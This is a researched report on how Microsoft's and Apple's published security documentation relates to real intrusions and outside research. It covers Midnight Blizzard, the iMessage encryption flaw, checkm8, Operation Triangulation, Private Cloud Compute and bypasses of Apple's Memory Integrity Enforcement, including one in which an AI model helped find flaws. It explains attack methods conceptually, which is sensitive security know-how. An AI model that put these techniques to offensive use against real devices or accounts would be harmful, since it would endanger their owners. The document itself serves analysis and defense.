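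A Russian state group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into the corporate email. In late November 2023, the group tried likely passwords on a few accounts, with too few attempts on each to set off an alarm. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) explains that the hackers got into an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. They then took over an old test application that still had extensive rights in the corporate network and used it to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes, including those of senior leaders.

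In January, Microsoft (2024) stated that the attack was "not the result of a vulnerability" in its products or services. If so, the weakness lay outside the SDL. Microsoft also wrote that its current policy would have required multifactor authentication on such an account, so it had a sound rule but had not applied it to an account that predated the rule. The company promised to bring its old systems up to current standards at once, even if this disrupted its business.

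The stolen email contained working secrets, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft, whereas the intruders of 2020 had found none in Microsoft's source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the email to reach source code and internal systems. The group had also taken correspondence with federal agencies. *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called this theft "a grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the affected agencies to reset any exposed credentials.

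By contrast, the July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, exploited errors in product code. The errors affected only servers that customers ran themselves. One let attackers pose as legitimate users, and another let them run their own code on the server. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to July 7 or earlier and attributes attacks to three groups based in China, one of which installed ransomware. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft had released a fix earlier in July, but hackers soon found ways around it and the company had to release another. Attackers also stole cryptographic keys from the servers, so customers had to replace them as well as install the fix.

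These errors fell within the SDL's scope, which runs from design to the response after release. Its designers expected some flaws to survive, so the errors alone do not show that Microsoft neglected the process. The incomplete fix is a stronger reason for doubt, because Microsoft's staff already knew about the flaws and were working on them.

### What the attackers needed

None of these intrusions depended on anything in the SDL documents. The attackers needed an authentication key, a guessable password or a flaw in SharePoint, none of which are in those documents. The SDL had also been public for about fifteen years before the first intrusion, so the timing does not suggest a link.

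Storm-0558 may have made some use of another kind of public document, Microsoft's instructions to developers. In them, Microsoft explained that an application had to check which system a key belonged to, and a careful reader might have guessed that some developers would forget. Microsoft thought the group could instead have found the flaw by trial and error. Either way, the group could not have exploited the flaw without the key. Developers also needed the instructions to avoid the same mistake.

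In 2021 the group also opened a variety of internal Microsoft documents, looking for designs that the company had not published. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it believed the group wanted information on how the company managed Azure and its identity systems. A capable attacker evidently thought descriptions of an in-house system were worth stealing, which is a reason to be cautious about publishing them. However, this attacker got access to the documents even though Microsoft had kept them private.

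Nobody knows how the group obtained the key, so nobody can rule out that a published detail helped. The known causes are that Microsoft lacked certain safeguards or failed to apply them. The test account, for example, was vulnerable because it lacked multifactor authentication, and hiding the policy that required it would not have made the account safer.

### The Secure Future Initiative and the checks on it

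Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023, after the theft of the key but before the Board's report. The program covers the company's own accounts and networks as well as its products. Microsoft calls the SDL a critical pillar of the program. The Board wanted Microsoft to share a reform plan with specific timelines. Microsoft has since published four progress reports.

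The company called SFI the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes this because Microsoft had not halted work on its main products, as it had for Trustworthy Computing, but accepts that the company seemed sincere. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, though that effort may or may not have made customers safer. The same report covered 28 objectives, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) matched the work to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework so customers could follow it in familiar terms.

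The latest of the four, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, ten are in none of these groups.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant multifactor authentication protects 99.97 percent of user-device pairings. It also reports that Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications and ended public access to more than 732,000 resources, and that credential isolation across internal boundaries is at 98.7 percent. The authentication and application figures are sensible things to measure because they concern weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard exploited. But if Microsoft had a million pairings, 300 would still be unprotected, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one account to get in. The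 count can also miss accounts that Microsoft has forgotten.

Microsoft reported these figures itself. The Board had recommended that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency check each year which security practices the major cloud companies were following, and publish the results even when a company refused to answer. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. He wrote this in April 2024, before the first progress report, so it can't be used to confirm the later figures.

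In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Board's, which left the Board unable to follow up on its recommendations. At the time, its members were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

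## Apple's security guide from 2012 and the researchers who tested its claims

In May 2012, Apple published *iOS Security*, a paper of about 20 pages on the operating system of the iPhone and iPad. It covers the checks that determine which software may run, the encryption of stored data, the protection of network connections, and the controls that let an owner or employer lock down a device or erase it remotely. Apple wrote very little about how its engineers work, whereas Microsoft published how its engineers build software but kept its products' threat models private.

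Apple wrote the guide for organizations that were deciding whether to allow iPhones on their networks. According to iTnews' *Apple releases iOS security guide*, the researcher Charles Miller noticed that the guide was in the business section of Apple's website and suspected that the company mainly wanted acceptance from corporate customers. Having wrongly predicted a new era of openness a few times before, Miller did not expect one now.

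iTnews also observed that researchers had already uncovered most of the features by reverse engineering. They had assumed, for instance, that iOS used address space layout randomization, which puts parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker cannot rely on finding them. Apple now confirmed it for the first time. A skilled attacker therefore learned rather little from the paper.

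### From a short paper to a 300-page guide

Apple revised the paper as iOS changed, and in December 2019 it published a broader guide, Apple Platform Security. MacRumors' *Apple Publishes New Apple Platform Security Guide* reported that this edition covered the Mac for the first time and appeared on the day Apple opened its bug bounty to the public. The 2021 edition added nearly a dozen topics and extended 15 others. Apple was responding to requests from the community, according to Dark Reading's *Apple Offers Closer Look at Its Platform Security Technologies, Features*. The December 2024 edition, Apple (2024), is about 300 pages long and includes watches, televisions, speakers and the Vision Pro headset.

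Apple's claims became more numerous, and some became more specific. Every iPhone chip contains a secret key, the UID, which is unique to the device. In 2012 Apple wrote that neither it nor its suppliers recorded this key, which was in effect a promise about conduct in the factory. By 2024 Apple could describe a mechanism in which, on chips from the A9 onward, a separate processor called the Secure Enclave generates the key during manufacture and writes it into the chip, so the key is never visible outside the device. Readers still have to take Apple's word for this, but researchers can at least look for mistakes in the mechanism.

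### The secure boot chain

When an iPhone is switched on, its main processor first runs the Boot ROM, a small program permanently written into the chip at the factory. The phone has no way to check this program. The Boot ROM contains Apple's public key, and Apple signs startup software with the matching private key. If anyone changes the software after Apple signs it, the signature fails a check against the public key.

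Each program in the chain checks the next one before running it. The Boot ROM checks a small loader, which checks a larger loader called iBoot, which checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then runs only apps whose signatures lead back to Apple. If a thief replaces the kernel with a version that allows unlimited passcode guesses, iBoot detects that the signature does not match, startup halts, and the device displays a prompt to connect to iTunes.

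Signatures alone would not stop a thief from installing an old version of iOS with a known flaw, because Apple once signed that version too. So before an installation, the device sends Apple's server measurements of the new software, its own identification number and a random value. The server signs these only if Apple still permits that version. The approval works only on the device with that identification number, and the random value prevents anyone from saving the approval and using it there later.

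The whole chain depends on the Boot ROM. Nobody can change it after manufacture, so Apple cannot fix a mistake in it with an update. The checkm8 exploit of 2019 took advantage of such a mistake on models up to the iPhone X. Any attacker could have learned from the 2012 paper that the Boot ROM was the best place to look, though people who modified iPhones for a living already knew this.

### Data protection

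The boot chain controls what runs on the phone. It does nothing about a thief who removes the memory chips and reads them with other equipment, so Apple also encrypts the data. For every new file, the phone creates a random 256-bit key and encrypts the file with it. It then encrypts that file key with a class key, which many files share. For the more sensitive classes, it protects the class key with yet another key, which it calculates from the owner's passcode and the UID:

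protecting key = f(passcode, UID)

No software can read the UID. A program can only send data to the chip's encryption engine and get back the result, so the files can't be decrypted if the memory chips are moved to another phone. Because the keys are layered, the phone only has to re-encrypt a few class keys, not the files, when the owner changes the passcode. To erase everything, it deletes one further key, which it needs to recover any of the file keys.

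The classes differ in how long their keys stay available. In the strictest, Complete Protection, the phone discards the class key about ten seconds after it locks. In a weaker class, which researchers call After First Unlock, the key stays in memory from the first time the owner enters the passcode until the phone restarts. The weaker class lets a locked phone read the contact list, which it must do to show the name of the person who has just sent a text.

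### What 80 milliseconds per guess implies

Only the phone's own chip can combine a guessed passcode with the UID, so an attacker must make every guess on that phone. Apple disclosed that it had made the calculation slow enough that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds. Trying all N possible codes therefore takes about N × 0.08 seconds. The last column of the table uses a much slower rate, explained below.

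| Passcode | Possible codes | All codes at 80 milliseconds each | All codes at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 69 days |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours | 19 years |
| Nine digits | 1 billion | 2½ years | 19,000 years |
| Six lowercase letters or digits | 36⁶, or 2.2 billion | 5½ years | 41,000 years |

On average, an attacker finds the code in half the time. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (Zinkus, Jois and Green, 2021) gives slightly shorter times for the first two rows because Apple rules out some codes as too easy to guess.

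The 2012 paper gives the figures of 2½ and 5½ years but leaves out the 13 minutes needed to try every four-digit code, although Apple suggested four-digit codes at the time. Readers could calculate that time themselves, and could also see the value of requiring each guess to run on the phone's own chip. If attackers could copy the encrypted data to 10,000 computers, each as fast as the phone, they could try every six-character code in under five hours instead of 5½ years.

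The lock screen also imposes increasingly long waits after wrong guesses, and the owner can set the phone to erase itself after ten failures. Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a randomly chosen four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. The chances are higher in practice because so many owners pick the same codes.

The paper attributed the waits to "the iOS interface", a phrase more useful to an attacker than the 80-millisecond figure. It implies that the software imposed the waits separately from the slow calculation, so someone who bypassed the lock screen would face only the calculation. As the table shows, guessing is then practical against four or six digits but hopeless against six random letters and digits, which would take 5½ years. A seventh character raises that to about 200 years. Publishing the 80-millisecond figure did not weaken the long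 passcode, as Kerckhoffs's principle predicts. The figure was not much of a secret anyway, since anyone who could run their own code on an iPhone could have timed a guess.

Apple later made passcodes harder to guess. With iOS 9, it made six digits the default instead of four, which multiplied the number of possible passcodes by 100. From the iPhone 5s onward, the Secure Enclave limits guesses even if an attacker controls the main processor.

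The iPhone 5C had no Secure Enclave, which mattered in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple's help to get into one that had belonged to an attacker in the San Bernardino shooting. Kleppmann (2016) used the rate of 12 guesses per second from Apple's guide to explain the dispute to general readers in *Should law enforcement services have a backdoor into smartphones?* Later that year, the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov cheaply got around the limit on passcode guesses on an iPhone 5C. According to Zinkus and colleagues, he copied the phone's storage and restored the copy after some failed guesses, which reset the count of failures.

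The forensics company Elcomsoft reported the rate of one guess every 10 minutes for GrayKey, a device sold to police for unlocking iPhones. The rate applied to a phone whose owner had not unlocked it since switching it on. At that speed, even a six-digit passcode is safe for practical purposes.

### The flaw in iMessage

Apple's messaging service, iMessage, dates from 2011. It encrypts messages end to end, so in principle even Apple cannot read them. In 2015 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, read the description of this encryption in Apple's guide, thought it looked weak, and told Apple's engineers. According to a press account that Schneier quotes in *iMessage Encryption Flaw Found and Fixed*, the flaw remained after a few months, and Green and his students decided to demonstrate it with a working attack.

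In the abstract of *Dancing on the Lip of the Volcano*, Garman, Green and colleagues (2016) wrote that nobody had yet subjected Apple's iMessage protocol to rigorous cryptanalysis, even though it was among the most widely used of its kind. Metzger (2016) sent the abstract to a cryptography mailing list in a post titled *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks on Apple iMessage*.

Green (2016) explained the design in *Attack of the Week*. The sender's phone encrypts the message with a random key k, encrypts k with the recipient's public key so that only the recipient can recover it, and then signs the whole package. To encrypt the message M, the phone turns k into a long stream of random-looking bits, S, and computes C = M ⊕ S, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Flipping a bit of C therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted message. In the usual computer code for letters, "c" is 01100011 and "d"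 is 01100100, so someone can turn an encrypted "c" into a "d" by flipping its last three bits, even if they cannot read the rest of the message.

Designers normally prevent this by adding a message authentication code, a check value that only someone who knows the key can compute. Apple relied on the sender's signature instead. But an attacker who intercepts a package can strip off the signature, alter the contents, sign the result from her own iMessage account and send it to the original recipient. The new signature is valid, but it proves only who signed the package, not that the signer could read the contents.

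The attacker still needs to learn whether the phone could decrypt an altered message properly, and the researchers used photo messages to find out. A message with a photo contains the photo's decryption key and the web address from which the phone fetches the encrypted picture. The researchers changed the address to point to their own server, then made small changes elsewhere in the message. The phone contacted their server only when the changed message still decrypted properly. They worked out the photo's key from the results of many such changes.

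The attack took more than 70 hours and about 2¹⁸ (262,000) messages, none of them visible to the phone's owner. Threatpost's *Apple Patches Serious iMessage Crypto Flaws* reported that the team could usually recover up to 224 of the key's 256 bits this way and found the rest by trying the possibilities on ordinary computers. Obtaining an encrypted message was the hard part, because an attacker would have to hack or legally compel Apple, which kept undelivered messages for up to 30 days, or break the encryption of the connection to Apple's servers. That restricts the attack mostly to governments and very capable criminals.

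This use of Apple's guide can be traced, and it helped Apple's users. Ian Miers, one of the students, told Threatpost that the oversight was in a diagram of the encryption. Green also credited a group from the security company Quarkslab, which had earlier reverse-engineered the protocol. Someone could in principle have found the flaw from Quarkslab's work alone, but the reader who noticed it was reading Apple's account.

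The team reported the attack in November 2015. Apple had already made interception harder that autumn, in iOS 9, by having its apps accept only particular certificates from its servers. In March 2016 it released iOS 9.3, in which the phone stores the encrypted copies of k it receives and rejects any repeats. This stops the attack, which has to send the same encrypted k every time because the attacker cannot make a useful variant of it. Softpedia's *Cryptography Experts Say Apple Needs to Replace iMessage Encryption* reported that Apple had adopted most of the researchers' suggestions but that the researchers still wanted a major overhaul. Green advised replacing the protocol with the one from the messaging app Signal.

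Apple fixed the flaw long after publishing the design. Green's concern, based on his reading, had not been enough to get it fixed. As far as an outsider can tell, months of unpaid work by a professor and four graduate students led Apple to act.

### Taking apart the Secure Enclave

The guide was less help to the next group. In *Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor*, Mandt, Solnik and Wang (2016) told the Black Hat security conference that very little public information existed on the component, all of it from Apple. They also had Apple's patent, but it gave only an overview, without details of the actual product. It was unclear which services the Secure Enclave offered, who could call on them and how well it would resist attack.

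The researchers answered many of these questions by reverse engineering. They could not read the program that starts the Secure Enclave, so they looked for places where Apple might have reused its code. The main processor's iBoot and an ordinary program supplied with iOS both handle startup files in the same format as the Secure Enclave's, and Apple had left many function names in the iOS program. The researchers inferred from those names that the Secure Enclave used two of Apple's code libraries, one of which Apple had published as open source, and this gave them a good idea of the code they could not read.

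The researchers' findings mostly support Apple's claim that the Secure Enclave is isolated. It has its own processor core and operating system, and the main processor communicates with it through a mailbox of eight-byte messages. A hardware filter stops the main processor from reading the Secure Enclave's memory.

They also found a weakness in how the Secure Enclave protected its data. It had only 4,096 bytes of working memory to itself, so it kept most of its data in encrypted form in the phone's ordinary memory chips, but it did not check whether that data had changed. Someone able to tamper with those chips could corrupt any 16-byte block undetected, but could not choose what the block would decrypt to. Zinkus and colleagues note in their summary of the study that the Secure Enclave's software also lacked address space layout randomization. Apple had announced in 2012 that the main system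 had this defense.

Apple now describes a check value that the Secure Enclave stores beside each block of memory and verifies whenever it reads the block. If the check fails, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. Starting with the A11 in 2017, Apple's chips also detect attempts to put back an old block with its old check value. Apple may have been responding to the talk, or it may have already planned the change, since chips take years to design. Apple credits nobody in the guide, so the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

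### What police could get from a locked phone

Zinkus and colleagues, also from Johns Hopkins, asked why American police seemed to be getting into phones more often even though phone encryption had improved greatly. They compared what Apple and Google had published with more than a decade of public evidence on attacks, including Department of Homeland Security tests of police tools, court records and the blogs of companies that sell such tools. They did little hands-on testing. Their account of how iOS protects data relies largely on Apple's guides, though they could also draw on Mandt and colleagues for the internals of the Secure Enclave and on published teardowns for changes in hardware.

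Their main finding was that most data in Apple's own apps was in the weaker data protection class, After First Unlock, as was the data in other companies' apps unless the developers chose otherwise. People seldom restart their phones, so police usually seize a phone with the keys for that class already in memory. A tool that exploits a flaw in iOS can then get the phone to decrypt the files. The passcode arithmetic is irrelevant in that case because nobody has to guess the passcode. The encryption Apple described was sound, but it protected less data in daily use than a casual reader of the guide might suppose.

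Apple's cloud service had a similar gap. Apple advertised end-to-end encryption for messages stored in iCloud, but if the owner also turned on iCloud backup, the backup included the key to those messages in a form Apple could read. The researchers found this in Apple's public documentation, but they thought the documents and settings made it hard to tell which data Apple could decrypt.

They also found strong signs that someone had defeated the Secure Enclave's limit on guesses. In 2018 leaked images appeared to show GrayKey trying six-digit codes on an iPhone X, with an estimated 2 days and 4 hours to go. If a million codes remained, each guess would take about 0.19 seconds, which is slower than the 80 milliseconds in Apple's guide but far too fast for a phone whose delays between guesses were working. Police records later showed successful passcode recovery on models up to the iPhone X.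 GrayKey's maker has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the guide helped. An attacker could have learned from the guide that the Secure Enclave was the obstacle, but would still have had to find a way past it.

Apple did not dispute the findings in its reply. HotHardware's *If You Think Your Encrypted iOS Or Android Phone Is Safe* reports a spokesperson saying that such attacks are very expensive to develop, require the device itself and work only until Apple fixes the flaws. The spokesperson added that Apple focused on hackers, thieves and criminals. The researchers fairly answered that criminals can also exploit a flaw that police can exploit. They wanted Apple to move more data into Complete Protection and to encrypt backups so that the company could not read them.

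### Omissions and missing editions

In a 2021 interview, Maximilian Zinkus, who led the iOS part of the study, called the guides "a really useful resource". Other researchers agreed, with reservations. Will Strafach, who has studied iOS for many years, said that everything can be reverse engineered, but a document from Apple shows a feature's intentions and limits. This is probably the guide's main value to testers, who can learn what a phone does by taking it apart and can recognize mistakes if they also know what Apple meant it to do.

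Most of the complaints were about missing information. Strafach wanted to know how Apple's new Mac chips start other operating systems safely. Patrick Wardle, who specializes in Mac security, wanted more practical advice on locking down a system. Zinkus and his colleagues had found Apple's documentation vague on several points, including how the Face ID hardware passes its data to the Secure Enclave, and had to speculate.

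Apple also kept no central archive of old editions, and the web address of its *iOS Security Guide* began showing the newer guide instead. The Johns Hopkins team gathered copies going back to 2012 from other people and put them online. Readers could then compare editions, which Apple's list of changes at the end of each guide only partly allows. Zinkus asked for footnotes marking each change where it occurs and for the technical reasons behind the changes.

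In the May 2012 edition of its security guide, Apple wrote that iOS stored location data under Complete Protection. The February 2014 edition still put location data in a class with very strong encryption, but by October 2014 the paragraph was gone. Zinkus and colleagues treated this as circumstantial evidence that Apple had weakened the protection. Apple may instead have left the protection unchanged and only stopped promising it, and an outsider cannot tell which from the documents alone.

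## Attacks on Apple devices from 2017 to 2026, and Apple's move to designs outsiders can verify

For years, researchers could not check Apple's account of the Secure Enclave by reading its firmware (its built-in software), because Apple shipped it encrypted. In August 2017 a hacker known as xerub published a key that decrypts the firmware on the iPhone 5s. iPhone in Canada's *Hacker Publishes Decryption Key for Apple's Secure Enclave Processor* quotes him as worried by the secrecy, which he thought added very little to security.

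The leaked key opened the Secure Enclave's firmware but not the storage where the Secure Enclave keeps its data, as David Schuetz explained in a comment reproduced in *iPhone Secure Enclave Firmware Key Found* (2017), on Michael Tsai's blog. Some news reports were therefore wrong to predict stolen passwords and fingerprints. Apple also told Threatpost that user data would not be at risk even if the key was genuine. Experts quoted in TechTarget's *iPhone Secure Enclave firmware encryption key leaked* thought the leak might improve security in the end, since more people could now look for mistakes.

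A firmware key is a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because one leak exposes the software on every phone of that model, whereas the key that protects an owner's files differs from phone to phone. GrayKey, a police tool that appeared to be guessing passcodes on an iPhone X in 2018, is the best reason to doubt that the leak of the iPhone 5s firmware key was harmless. GrayKey's maker could have studied the iPhone 5s firmware for clues about newer models, but the only evidence that it did is the timing.

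### A boot flaw that Apple could not repair

On September 27, 2019, a researcher who goes by axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit (a working way to use a flaw) for the Boot ROM, the first program an iPhone runs. According to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019), the exploit affected devices with A5 to A11 chips, including the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X. Because the Boot ROM can't be changed, these devices will always have the flaw.

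Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) explained that an attacker needs the phone in hand to use checkm8. The attacker also has to run the exploit again each time the phone starts, as Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* notes. Checkm8 is most useful to a thief on models without a Secure Enclave, such as the iPhone 5C, where altered software can skip the lock screen's waits between passcode guesses.

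checkm8 exploits an error in how the Boot ROM handles certain USB requests. Apple's guide showed how much depended on the Boot ROM but did not reveal this error. axi0mX wrote on Twitter that the clue was Apple's 2018 fix for the same mistake in the USB code of iBoot, a later program in the boot chain. Even when a company doesn't describe a component, anyone can compare the versions before and after a fix. The source code of an older iBoot had also leaked in February 2018, which gave other researchers another place to look.

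Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones for testing, explains in *iOS/iPadOS 26 and the "Trust, but Can't Verify" Crisis* that testers also relied on checkm8 for years to examine iOS on real devices. They lost this method for current iPhone software with iOS 17, which does not run on the iPhone X. Corellium profits when physical test phones are scarce, but it is easy to check which iPhones can run iOS 17.

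In June 2026 a team called Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, another boot exploit that Apple cannot fix with an update. It targets devices with the A12 and A13 chips, which are used in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 generations. The exploit combines a hardware bug in the USB controller with a mistake in how the firmware configures the device, according to *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* (Mendes, 2026). The team gave Apple its findings first and coordinated the release with the company.

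### Operation Triangulation and the undocumented hardware

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered spyware on its own employees' iPhones, installed in an attack known as Operation Triangulation. The attack began with an invisible iMessage attachment and required no action from the victim. After several steps the attackers controlled the kernel, but the hardware still prevented the kernel from changing the most sensitive parts of memory. Apple had described this protection in its guide, but not what the attackers used to bypass it.

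The attackers bypassed it by writing to hardware registers, which are addresses through which software controls a component. They had to know where the registers were, what they did and how to calculate a check value that the hardware required. Kaspersky (2023) reported that this worked on iPhones running iOS versions up to 16.6. Apple blocked this method in an update in July 2023.

Kaspersky's Boris Larin told The Stack that his team did not know how the attackers had learned of the feature, what it was originally for, or whether Apple had even designed it. Hector Martin, a developer who had worked on running Linux on Apple's chips, told The Stack he could believe that an insider had leaked the information or that Apple had accidentally left it in some software. He also suspected that internal Apple debugging tools were circulating among certain groups.

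Larin said hardware makers rely on obscurity because hardware is harder to reverse engineer than software. He called this "a flawed approach, because sooner or later, all secrets are revealed." Obscurity did fail here, though it may have delayed other attackers for years. It also hid the feature from researchers who would have reported it. If Apple had published the register addresses without blocking the registers, attackers would have gained a way past the memory protection, but an engineer preparing the description would probably have noticed the problem and had them blocked first. Kaspersky similarly advised developers to remove debugging tools and hidden access before a product ships.

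### Apple's limits on outside research

While Apple was describing more of its defenses, it also tried to control who could test them. In August 2019 it sued Corellium, which provided virtual iPhones, for copyright infringement. Corellium's customers could pause a virtual iPhone, inspect its memory and restore it after a crash, none of which was easy on a real one. In December 2020 a federal judge in Florida ruled that Corellium's virtual iPhones were fair use. Apple's separate claim that Corellium had evaded its technical locks remained, and the companies settled it in August 2021.

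Apple then appealed the copyright ruling. In May 2023 the appeals court agreed that Corellium's copying of iOS was fair use, but sent questions about icons, wallpapers and customers' conduct back to the lower court. The companies settled the remaining claims that December. Corellium stayed in business, though a smaller research group facing the same lawsuit might well have given up.

Apple was also late to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It started its bug bounty in 2016, six years after Google, with a top award of $200,000, and at first accepted only invited researchers. In December 2019 it opened the program to everyone and raised the top award to $1 million before bonuses. It raised the top award again in 2025, to $2 million.

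In 2020 Apple began lending selected researchers special iPhones on which they could run their own tools. Participants had to report flaws promptly and, in most cases, could not publish them until a date Apple set. Google's Project Zero, a team that publishes flaws after 90 days, said these terms appeared to exclude it. In 2023 Apple credited participants with finding 130 serious vulnerabilities.

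Stronger protections have a similar effect on researchers, whether or not Apple intends it. The mobile security company iVerify says that people trying to jailbreak their phones (remove Apple's restrictions on software) did most of the early work of understanding iOS. It adds that critics once thought Apple was mainly protecting its App Store revenue, but that protections introduced since 2018 have also hindered real attackers. In *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*, the forensics firm Elcomsoft makes clear that its tools can't get low-level access to the phone's files without an exploit. Honest testers also need an exploit to get that access.

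### How Private Cloud Compute proves what it runs

Apple took a different approach with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024. The system's servers handle Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone has to send them personal data in a form they can process. Customers can't take the servers apart, so they would have had no way to check a written promise to delete the data.

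Apple publishes the image of every software version it runs on the servers, according to its announcement as quoted on ComputerBase. For each image, it calculates a measurement, a short value that changes if even one bit of the software changes. It records the measurement in a public log designed so that Apple can add entries but cannot remove or change them without detection.

When a server starts, its hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result together with the server's public encryption key. The user's device checks that the signature comes from genuine Apple hardware and looks for the measurement in the log. If L is the set of logged measurements and H(s) is the measurement of the software s on the server, the device sends its request only if

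H(s) ∈ L

It encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.

Suppose a government orders Apple to keep copies of people's requests, and an engineer adds one line of code to do it. The added line changes the software's measurement, so users' devices refuse to send the new version anything unless Apple lists it in the log. Once it is listed, researchers can download it and find the added line. Apple could still obey the order, but it would have difficulty hiding that it had.

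Researchers can study the software without access to Apple's data center. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offered tools for checking the log, downloading each release and running it on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. In this research environment, they can send requests to demonstration models, modify the software and watch it run. The Stack reported that the environment includes a virtual Secure Enclave, which Apple had never before opened to research in this way. Apple also released the server versions of the Secure Enclave's firmware and iBoot without encryption. Seven years earlier, researchers had needed xerub's leaked key to read firmware of this kind.

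Apple released source code for only some components, under a license that limits its use, and offered bounties of up to $1 million for serious flaws. Researchers have to study the other components as compiled programs, which is slower than reading source code.

A reader of the iPhone guide can judge whether a design is sensible but not whether Apple built it. With Private Cloud Compute, a user's device checks the software on the server before each request, and researchers can examine the same software. Users and researchers still have to trust Apple's chips to measure the software and sign the result correctly. The log of software versions also doesn't show whether a version contains a programming error, because a flawed program still has a valid measurement.

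So far, little is publicly known about how closely outsiders have examined the system with these tools, or what they have found. The system may be sound, or few people may have spent long enough on it to find serious flaws.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and later extended it to Macs with the M5 chip. MIE is designed to prevent attacks that exploit memory corruption, including the buffer overruns that Microsoft's programmers were trying to prevent. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains the design and the reasons for it in unusual detail.

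When a program asks for a block of memory, the system gives the block a secret tag. If the program tries to use the block without the right tag, the hardware stops the access and the system can shut the program down. For example, if a program copies a 200-character file name into a 64-byte block, the hardware stops the copy when it reaches the next block, because neighboring blocks have different tags. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so an old reference no longer works.

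A tag has four bits, which allow 16 values, so an attacker has about a 1 in 16 chance of guessing one correctly and a 1 in 256 chance of doing so twice. Those odds are poor for the attacker only if the tags stay secret and a wrong guess is caught immediately. Apple therefore rejected a faster mode that reports errors late. It also frequently refreshes the generator that picks the tags, and it designed the chips so that tag values do not measurably affect how long operations take.

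This follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely, since Apple published the mechanism and keeps only the tags secret. The design's history also shows some benefit from publication. The chip designer Arm published the original tagging specification in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple found weaknesses in it as a defense against attackers and worked with Arm on an improved version, released in 2022. Apple, as an important customer, might have seen the specification anyway, but other chip makers can now use the improvements.

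Apple's attack team tested MIE from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild attacks that spyware makers had used against iPhones but could not get any of them to work, even after substituting different flaws. Apple acknowledged that MIE misses some errors, such as an overrun that stays inside a single block. The whole block has the same tag, so the hardware has no mismatch to detect. Apple's disclosure gave attackers a hint about where to look, although anyone who understands memory tagging could have worked it out.

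### AI-assisted attempts to defeat it

Outsiders got past MIE within a year. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit for macOS 26.4.1 on an M5 Mac. The exploit let someone who could already run ordinary programs on the computer take full control of it. Calif found the flaws on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped find the flaws and develop the attack, but Calif wrote that getting past MIE itself required human expertise. Calif gave Apple its report in person and held back the 55 pages of technical detail until Apple could fix the flaws.

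Calif then attacked the iPhone. In *iPhone* (2026), it posted its October 16 demonstrations from the Hexacon conference in Paris. They included a jailbreak that survives a restart without help from a computer, the first for a current iPhone since iOS 9. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* explains that the victim only has to open a PDF sent through iMessage or Signal. The jailbreak worked on iOS 27.0.1, and on the folding iPhone Duo with iOS 27.1. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that the attack got past MIE, and Calif expected iOS 27.2 to fix most of the flaws. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against real victims.

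On November 3, Calif showed an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables features spyware often exploits. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reported that the phone was running a version older than iOS 27.2 and that the victim had to accept a PDF over AirDrop. The attack survived a later update to iOS 27.2. Nobody has established whether it can infect a phone that already runs that version.

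Stefan Esser, a member of the team, said that the app that opened the PDF had MIE protection only when Lockdown Mode was on, and that the team had got around it even then. Apple had written in its post that MIE covered the kernel and more than 70 other processes, but did not list them. An attacker would want to know which programs were left out, and Calif found one without a published list, so withholding the list did not protect the phone from a skilled team.

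In March 2026 Apple had said it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. Calif's demonstration does not contradict this, because it was research. Esser dismissed such statements as mainly marketing.

Calif had read Apple's claims about MIE, since it repeated them in its announcement. The technical reports are still private, so it is not known whether any detail of the published design helped Calif build the attacks. Apple's account describes the defenses an attacker has to beat, but Calif also had to find flaws in the code, and its AI tools helped it do that.

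### Exploit kits on older phones

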